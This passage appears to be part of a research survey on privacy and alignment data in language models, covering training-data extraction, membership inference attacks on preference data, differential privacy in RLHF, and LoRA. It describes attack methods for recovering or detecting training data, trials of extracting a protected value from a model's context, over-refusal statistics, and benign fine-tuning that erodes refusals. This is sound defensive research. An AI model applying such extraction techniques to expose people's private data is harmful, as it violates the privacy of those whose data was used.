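Finished models can also leak their alignment data, as Barbero and colleagues found with OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero. In their largest test, they collected a million outputs from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and matched each one to the closest of the model's 939,000 SFT examples.

The amount of training data recovered depends on what counts as a match. String similarity (1 minus the normalized edit distance) cannot exceed the length of the shorter text divided by that of the longer. If the model reproduces a question perfectly but leaves out the worked solution that made up half of the training example, the score is at most 0.5, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. In one case, the model produced a problem about interest on a bank loan with the same numbers as the original and nearly the same wording. The training example also had five answer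 options and some working, and the string similarity was 0.43.

Barbero and colleagues instead compared texts by meaning, using an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers. The bank-loan problem scored 0.97, above their cut-off of 0.95. Matching by meaning found at least ten times as much because the model's outputs were full of added options, reworded instructions and changed figures, which make little difference to an embedding. They chose the cut-off by hand after looking at examples, so the exact multiple depends on their judgment.

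The recovered data was good enough to train on. A 7-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on about 930,000 filtered outputs scored 78.5% on GSM8K, compared with 73.8% for one trained on the original data. It did worse on an instruction-following test, scoring 50.3% against 66.2%. The result matters to a company that wants to keep its data from competitors, but it is weak evidence of memorization, because training on a good model's outputs tends to help even if none of them are copied from its training data.

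Barbero and colleagues include safety data in their definition of alignment data, and OLMo 2's SFT mix contains a lot of it. They don't say how much of the data they recovered was safety data, and the matches they print are mostly math problems. One printed comparison involves a safety prompt from the training data, a request for a story with all refusal language removed. The model's output was a question about a film, and the similarity was 0.80, too low to count as a match. The study therefore shows that SFT data can leak from an aligned model, but not that refusals or the requests that prompt them do.

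There is a reason to take the possibility seriously. In a safety example, the sensitive part is usually the user's message. SFT normally trains the model only on the answer $A$ and not on the prompt $Q$, which ought to protect the message. Barbero and colleagues found that the model reproduced prompts anyway, and they suggest how this could happen. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the answer changes the log probability of the prompt by about

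$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log P(A\mid Q)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log P(Q)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta$ term is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. If the two directions point partly the same way, learning the answer also makes the prompt more probable. That seems likely when the answer repeats words from the prompt, as solutions to math problems do. A short stock refusal repeats almost none of the prompt, so the effect may be weaker for safety data. Barbero and colleagues present the idea as speculation and do not measure how similar the directions are.

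### Private details in the prompt

Some research on alignment and privacy deals with data that was never in the training set. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) aligned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, using SFT followed by either PPO or DPO, and tested them on toxicity, bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. Privacy leakage rose by 12% on average, and most of the increase came from PPO and DPO rather than SFT. The 12% appears to be a relative increase, like the other figures reported with it.

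One of the privacy prompts contains four people's phone numbers, an instruction that phone numbers are private, and a request for one of the numbers. A model that gives the number discloses something it was told to protect, but its answer doesn't reveal whether the number was in its training data. Some of the details in the 1,800 prompts were invented at random.

The result is still relevant to what safety training does. Li and colleagues suggest that preference data, especially the helpfulness part, makes a model more inclined to comply with the latest request without teaching it why privacy matters. The increase occurred even though the dataset also includes harmlessness data.

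Models that refuse more often can still leak private data. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that one form of SFT for reasoning raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.24% to 95.03%. In a separate privacy test, models with this kind of training leaked email addresses 76% to 94% of the time, even when given examples of how to protect them.

A reply can also leak information while refusing to share it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 trials in which someone tried to extract a protected value from the model's context. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which quoted it while declining to share it. Zhang and Mireshghallah identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which would count such an answer as a refusal even though it contained the address.

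## Training for safety and privacy together

One way to train for safety and privacy together is to include examples that teach the model to withhold private details. Yang, Liu and Li tried this in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They mixed preference pairs about keeping an identifier private with ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, aligned two small models with DPO, and ran membership inference attacks on the larger one. The overall attack AUROC fell from 0.804 to about 0.6, but with the most privacy data, the harmlessness pairs were as exposed as before.

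### Pairs that favor withholding an identifier

Every training run used the same 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The added privacy pairs concerned 100 invented identifiers, called canaries, which let researchers test the trained model for traces of them without using anyone's real data. In each privacy pair, the chosen response withheld the identifier and the rejected response revealed it. Some canaries appeared once and others five or ten times, for a total of 538 privacy pairs. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of each model: one with no privacy pairs, one with half of them, one with all of them, and one with each privacy pair included twice.

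Every version got 100 training steps regardless of the pool's size, so most pairs in the pool were never used. Yang and colleagues count the pairs used in training as members and the unused pairs as non-members. This is a good design because chance decides which pairs are members, so the two groups should not differ in date or source. The attack is a version of PREMIA that compares average log probabilities per token.

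| Privacy rows in the pool | AUROC, all pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.795 | – |
| 269 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.469 |
| 538 | 0.629 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.539 |
| 1,076 | 0.596 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.493 |

The all-pairs column makes every dose look about equally protective, but much of its fall comes from a change in what the attack was tested on. As the dose rises, privacy pairs make up more of the test, and the attack does no better than guessing on them. If $p$ is their share, the overall score is roughly

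$$A_{\text{all}}\approx p^2A_{\text{privacy}}+(1-p)^2A_{\text{other}}+2p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12$$

The last term covers comparisons between a privacy pair and some other pair. If the two kinds of pair have very different scores, the result depends on the kind of pair and hardly at all on membership, so these comparisons average out to one half. If the privacy data had protected nothing and the attack had kept its original AUROC of about 0.805 on the other pairs, the overall AUROC would still have dropped to 0.69, 0.63 and 0.57 when the privacy share of the pool, $p$, was 21%, 35% and 52%. At the two higher shares, that accounts for the whole measured drop. Yang and colleagues also warn that the makeup of the test may explain part of the drop.

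The dip in the harmlessness column at the lower doses could be a real effect, but the samples are small. Each score for a single kind of pair uses 17 to 55 members and as many non-members per run, over three runs. With 25 of each, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.12 in one run. With the larger pools, the model also spent fewer of its 100 training steps on harmlessness pairs. Replacing ordinary pairs with privacy pairs, so that the pool size stays constant, would be a cleaner test.

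The row without privacy data may be the most useful part of the study because it compares safety data with other alignment data in the same model, which neither WildTrace nor OLMo-Detect did. The harmlessness data was about as exposed as the helpfulness data (0.795 and 0.815).

These models were not safe, though. On held-out harmlessness pairs, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 favored the response people had preferred only 44.4% of the time without privacy data, and 43.1%, 43.1% and 48.9% of the time as the amount of privacy data increased. The smaller Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, fell steadily from 46.1% to 42.7%. All of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The test had 150 pairs, so the fall from 44.4% to 43.1% amounts to two pairs, and the 48.9% score varied by about seven points between runs. The study therefore can't show whether privacy pairs reduce safety.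 It also can't test the idea that easy safety pairs leak little, because these models had not learned the preference.

### Lower than a model that never saw the canary

Yang and colleagues also measured the canaries directly, by giving the model the visible first part of an identifier and recording the average log probability per token of the hidden rest. They interpreted lower values as a weaker sign of memorization. On Gemma 2, the average fell from −7.3 without privacy data to −11.8, −12.6 and −31.9.

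But the model without privacy data had never trained on any of the canaries, so −7.3 is roughly the baseline for unseen identifiers. At −31.9, the average token of the hidden part has a probability of about 1 in 70 trillion, down from about 1 in 1,500. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and here every identifier is in a rejected response. This usefully makes the model very unlikely to recite the identifier, but an attacker with token probabilities could still treat an abnormally *low* probability as a sign of membership, as PREMIA does for rejected responses.

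The study did not score held-out canaries, so it is unclear whether a drop in score reveals that a canary was in the training data. If the scores of held-out canaries in the same format also fall just as far, the model learned a general rule and the drop does not help an attacker. If only the trained canaries' scores fall, an attacker could use the drop to identify them.

### A limit that holds for every attack

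Mixing in privacy pairs comes with no guarantee, and a better attack might undo whatever it achieves. Differential privacy (DP) limits all attacks at once. A training procedure $M$, which involves some randomness, satisfies it if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one training example can affect the model, and a smaller value is stricter. The small number $\delta$ allows this limit to fail in rare cases.

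The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Pick any attack and any example. Let $D$ contain the example and $D'$ lack it, and let $S$ be all the models on which the attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The argument holds regardless of the attacker's method, computing power, or knowledge of the other data. Applying the same definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, $1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR})+\delta$, which matters at large $\varepsilon$. With $\delta=0$, the two limits together cap the AUROC at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

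| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

At ε = 1 the protection is strong. If 1% of the candidates are members, at most 2.7% of the candidates an attacker flags at this false-positive rate would be members. At ε = 8 the guarantee does not rule out an almost perfect attack. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, which has to cover the most exposed example under the best conceivable attack, but the evidence for this extra protection comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

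The usual way to train under this constraint is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it computes the weight change each example would produce, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length $C$, adds them up, and adds random noise in proportion to $C$. Because each example's contribution is capped, the noise can hide it. The noise goes into the weights, so an attacker can't average it away by querying the model repeatedly, as they could if fresh noise were added to each of a classifier's answers.

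### Differential privacy at each stage of RLHF

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to a whole RLHF pipeline. It splits the private data into separate parts for SFT, the reward model and PPO, and assumes that each person contributes to only one part. Each stage can then use the full privacy budget, because no one's data is used in more than one stage.

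Wu and colleagues train the reward model with DP-SGD as well as the final model, even though only the final model is released. Protecting only the last stage would undermine the privacy accounting for DP-SGD, which relies on each step using a small random batch, so that most examples have no influence on most steps. If the reward model were trained without protection, its entire dataset would influence every PPO step through the scores. Once the reward model has been trained privately, they can use it freely, because anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is also private.

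PPO normally makes several passes over each batch of responses (one popular implementation defaults to four). Every extra pass would use up more of the privacy budget, so Wu and colleagues make a single pass over larger batches.

They tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts with three sizes of GPT-2. The table gives the average score from a reward model trained without privacy, before and after PPO.

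| SFT → PPO | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

At ε = 1, the only setting here that tightly limits attacks, PPO made every model worse than SFT alone. At ε = 4, PPO produced between a fifth and just over half of the gain it gives without privacy. The loss at ε = 4 was smaller on the easier task of writing positive movie reviews, where GPT-2 Large scored 3.20, compared with 3.32 without privacy, but it scored only 0.71 at ε = 1.

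Newer results on a larger model show a similar pattern. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces plain gradient descent with a private version of AdamW, the optimizer used in most language-model training. With DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the reward was 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. At ε = 1 it was 1.49, below the 1.60 the paper reports for ε = 0, where the data can have no influence. I would not rely on the exact figures, because some numbers in the paper's text disagree with its tables and it describes its privacy accounting in two different ways.

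Both papers protect one example at a time, which is not the same as protecting a person.

### One rater, many labels

A rater may judge hundreds of responses. If the guarantee gives each judgment a privacy budget of ε, a rater who made 50 judgments has a combined budget of 50ε, which gives that rater little protection. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead defines neighboring datasets as ones that can differ in all of one person's labels.

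The simplest way to protect a label is to flip it at random some of the time. To give a person with $m$ labels a total budget of ε, each label must stay true with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}}{1+e^{\varepsilon/m}}$$

With ε = 3, that is 95% for one label but only 51.5% for 50 labels, barely better than a coin toss. More data should help, but collecting more labels from each person makes this method worse.

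Their alternative computes, for each person, the average of the weight changes derived from that person's labels. When each person has many labels, these averages tend to be similar across people, so the algorithm checks that most of them are close together, drops the outliers, and adds only enough noise to hide differences as large as those between the remaining averages.

On the Reddit task, with 1,800 people giving 50 labels each, GPT-4 judged a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained this way better than its SFT version in 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. Preference training therefore made the model worse at the stricter privacy setting. It helped at ε = 8, but that setting places almost no formal limit on an attacker.

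The guarantee also covers only the labels, because Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat prompts and responses as public. That assumption is reasonable for Reddit posts but not for safety data.

### Training on synthetic pairs

Gao and Yang take a different route in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, and keep the private text out of the aligned model altogether. Their method works as follows:

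1. A public model turns each private response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. The difference between the chosen and rejected lists represents what the rater preferred.
2. Private versions of standard statistical methods compress these differences to 20 numbers and sort them into five groups with similar tastes.
3. DP-SGD trains a simple reward model for each group.
4. A public chat model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. One of the reward models, picked at random in proportion to the size of its group, selects the best and the worst, which become a new preference pair.

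Developers can reuse the new pairs with any model and alignment method without further privacy loss. Gao and Yang tried them on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, using SFT and DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the one people had chosen. Before tuning, GPT-4o preferred the model's answer 12.1% of the time.

| Training data | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
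|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Synthetic pairs | 55.1% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Strict privacy lowered performance by less than four points with either kind of data, but the drop can be larger. On OpenAssistant conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on real pairs fell from 59.1% without privacy to 45.8% at ε = 4, while one trained on synthetic pairs fell only from 61.5% to 60.3%.

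Much of the synthetic pairs' advantage comes from the chat model that wrote the answers. Gao and Yang report that their method still outperforms private training on real pairs when both use the same prompts or the same answer-writing model. But when Llama 3 wrote the answers instead of Qwen3, the synthetic pairs did worse than private training for two of the three tuned models.

Their PREMIA-style attack on the OpenAssistant models, mentioned earlier, gave these scores:

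| AUROC | Real pairs, no privacy | Real pairs, ε = 4 | Synthetic pairs, no privacy | Synthetic pairs, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.654 | 0.629 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.701 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.505 |

The attack fails on models trained on the synthetic pairs, even without differential privacy, because these models never trained on the private text. A rater's preferences could still leak through the reward models, and this attack would not detect that. The noise added for differential privacy is meant to protect against this leak.

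The scores for real pairs at ε = 4 are within the theoretical limit of 0.98 but higher than one might hope. This may be because OpenAssistant often has several ranked replies to the same prompt. If several training pairs came from one conversation, a privacy guarantee for single pairs would protect that conversation much less than it protects a single pair. The same is true for a rater who contributed many labels.

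### Refusals under differential privacy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests after differentially private training. The win rates on Anthropic's data come closest, but they combine helpfulness with harmlessness and are based on a judge's comparison of two answers, not a count of refusals. Chen and colleagues tested their models on factual questions, reasoning, summaries and creative writing.

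The definition of differential privacy gives a reason to expect some conflict with safety training. Suppose a model trained without a certain safety example would refuse a certain request 5% of the time, averaged over the randomness of training. At ε = 1, the inequality that limits an attacker also means that adding the example can raise the refusal rate to at most $e\times5\%$, or about 14%. With three such examples the ceiling reaches 100%, though in practice the noise would make many more necessary. Thousands of examples teach a model to refuse bomb-making instructions, so it should still mostly learn to do so under differential privacy. But if an unusual borderline case appears only once in the data, the model can't learn it from that example without revealing that the example was there.

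A hate-speech classifier gives some idea of the tradeoff. In *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to label tweets as hateful or not. About 60% of the tweets belong to one class, so a model that always chose that class would be about 60% accurate.

| Training method | Accuracy | Attack AUROC |
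|---|---|---|
| All weights | 79.1% | 0.798 |
| All weights, ε = 2 | 72.4% | 0.543 |
| LoRA | 79.8% | 0.582 |
| LoRA, ε = 2 | 74.0% | 0.536 |

Differential privacy brought the attack close to guessing, but it also removed between a quarter and a third of the classifier's improvement over the 60%. On movie reviews, it lowered accuracy by only about two points. Amit and colleagues also found that attacks improved only slightly when they raised ε to values that give no meaningful theoretical guarantee. The noise can therefore help in practice even without that guarantee, though Gao and Yang's results on real preference pairs are a reason not to count on it.

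### Training fewer weights

In the hate-speech table, LoRA alone provides most of the protection without reducing accuracy. It trains 1.5 million added weights instead of RoBERTa's 125 million, which leaves less capacity to memorize training data. It also needs no noise and less computing power, and many developers already use it.

A stronger attack produces more mixed results. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same 10,000 news texts in both ways and then attacked them.

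| Members caught at 1% FPR | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA helped at every model size, but its advantage shrank from 55-fold to 6-fold as the models grew. On a different news dataset, the attack identified 46.7% of members in a LoRA-tuned Llama 2. The experiments covered only one LoRA setting, and telling better privacy from weaker learning would require comparing models at equal validation loss. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) ran fifteen attacks on LoRA-tuned models and reports an AUROC of 0.775 under what it calls conservative settings.

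LoRA is not enough to protect preference data from membership inference. Feng and colleagues trained their DPO models with LoRA, and attacks still reached AUROCs above 0.9 on Stack Exchange pairs. Yang and colleagues adapted only four layers of Gemma 2, and attacks detected the harmlessness pairs with an AUROC of 0.795.

Training fewer weights does not always reduce memorization. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022) found that tuning only a model's final layer led to more memorization than tuning every weight, or than any other method it tested, when the models predicted new text equally well.

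Prompt-based methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a few artificial tokens or vectors that steer the model. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods with LoRA and final-layer tuning on Llama 2 7B in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*. The table shows results for the best of four attacks. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts new text, so lower is better.

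| Method | Wikipedia text, AUROC | Perplexity | News summaries, AUROC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.930 | 9.03 | 0.965 | 4.45 |
| LoRA | 0.841 | 8.27 | 0.830 | 4.51 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.498 | 11.04 | 0.522 | 6.34 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.523 | 7.96 | 0.528 | 4.24 |
| P-tuning | 0.523 | 7.59 | 0.532 | 4.16 |

Prompt tuning and P-tuning had attacks near chance and the lowest perplexities, but a model can also have a low perplexity because it was already good at the task. Hou and colleagues suggest that these methods mostly redirect abilities the model already has and struggle to teach new patterns. On a third dataset, where the model turned structured facts into sentences, the best attack scored between 0.58 and 0.63 on the prompt-based methods, so they do leak when the model has something to learn. In Amit and colleagues' tests, prompt tuning cut another model's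 accuracy on the hateful tweets from 75.9% to 65.7%. A few trained tokens seem unlikely to teach a base model to refuse, though none of these studies tested this.

Ordinary training choices also affect how well the attack works. Amit and colleagues increased the batch size, adjusting the learning rate to keep accuracy about the same, and found that the attack became weaker.

LoRA does not protect a model's existing refusals, either. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on harmless data, using LoRA for 120 of the 138 models it produced. In 84 of the 138, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. A provider that fine-tunes with LoRA to protect a customer's data can therefore still end up with a less safe model.
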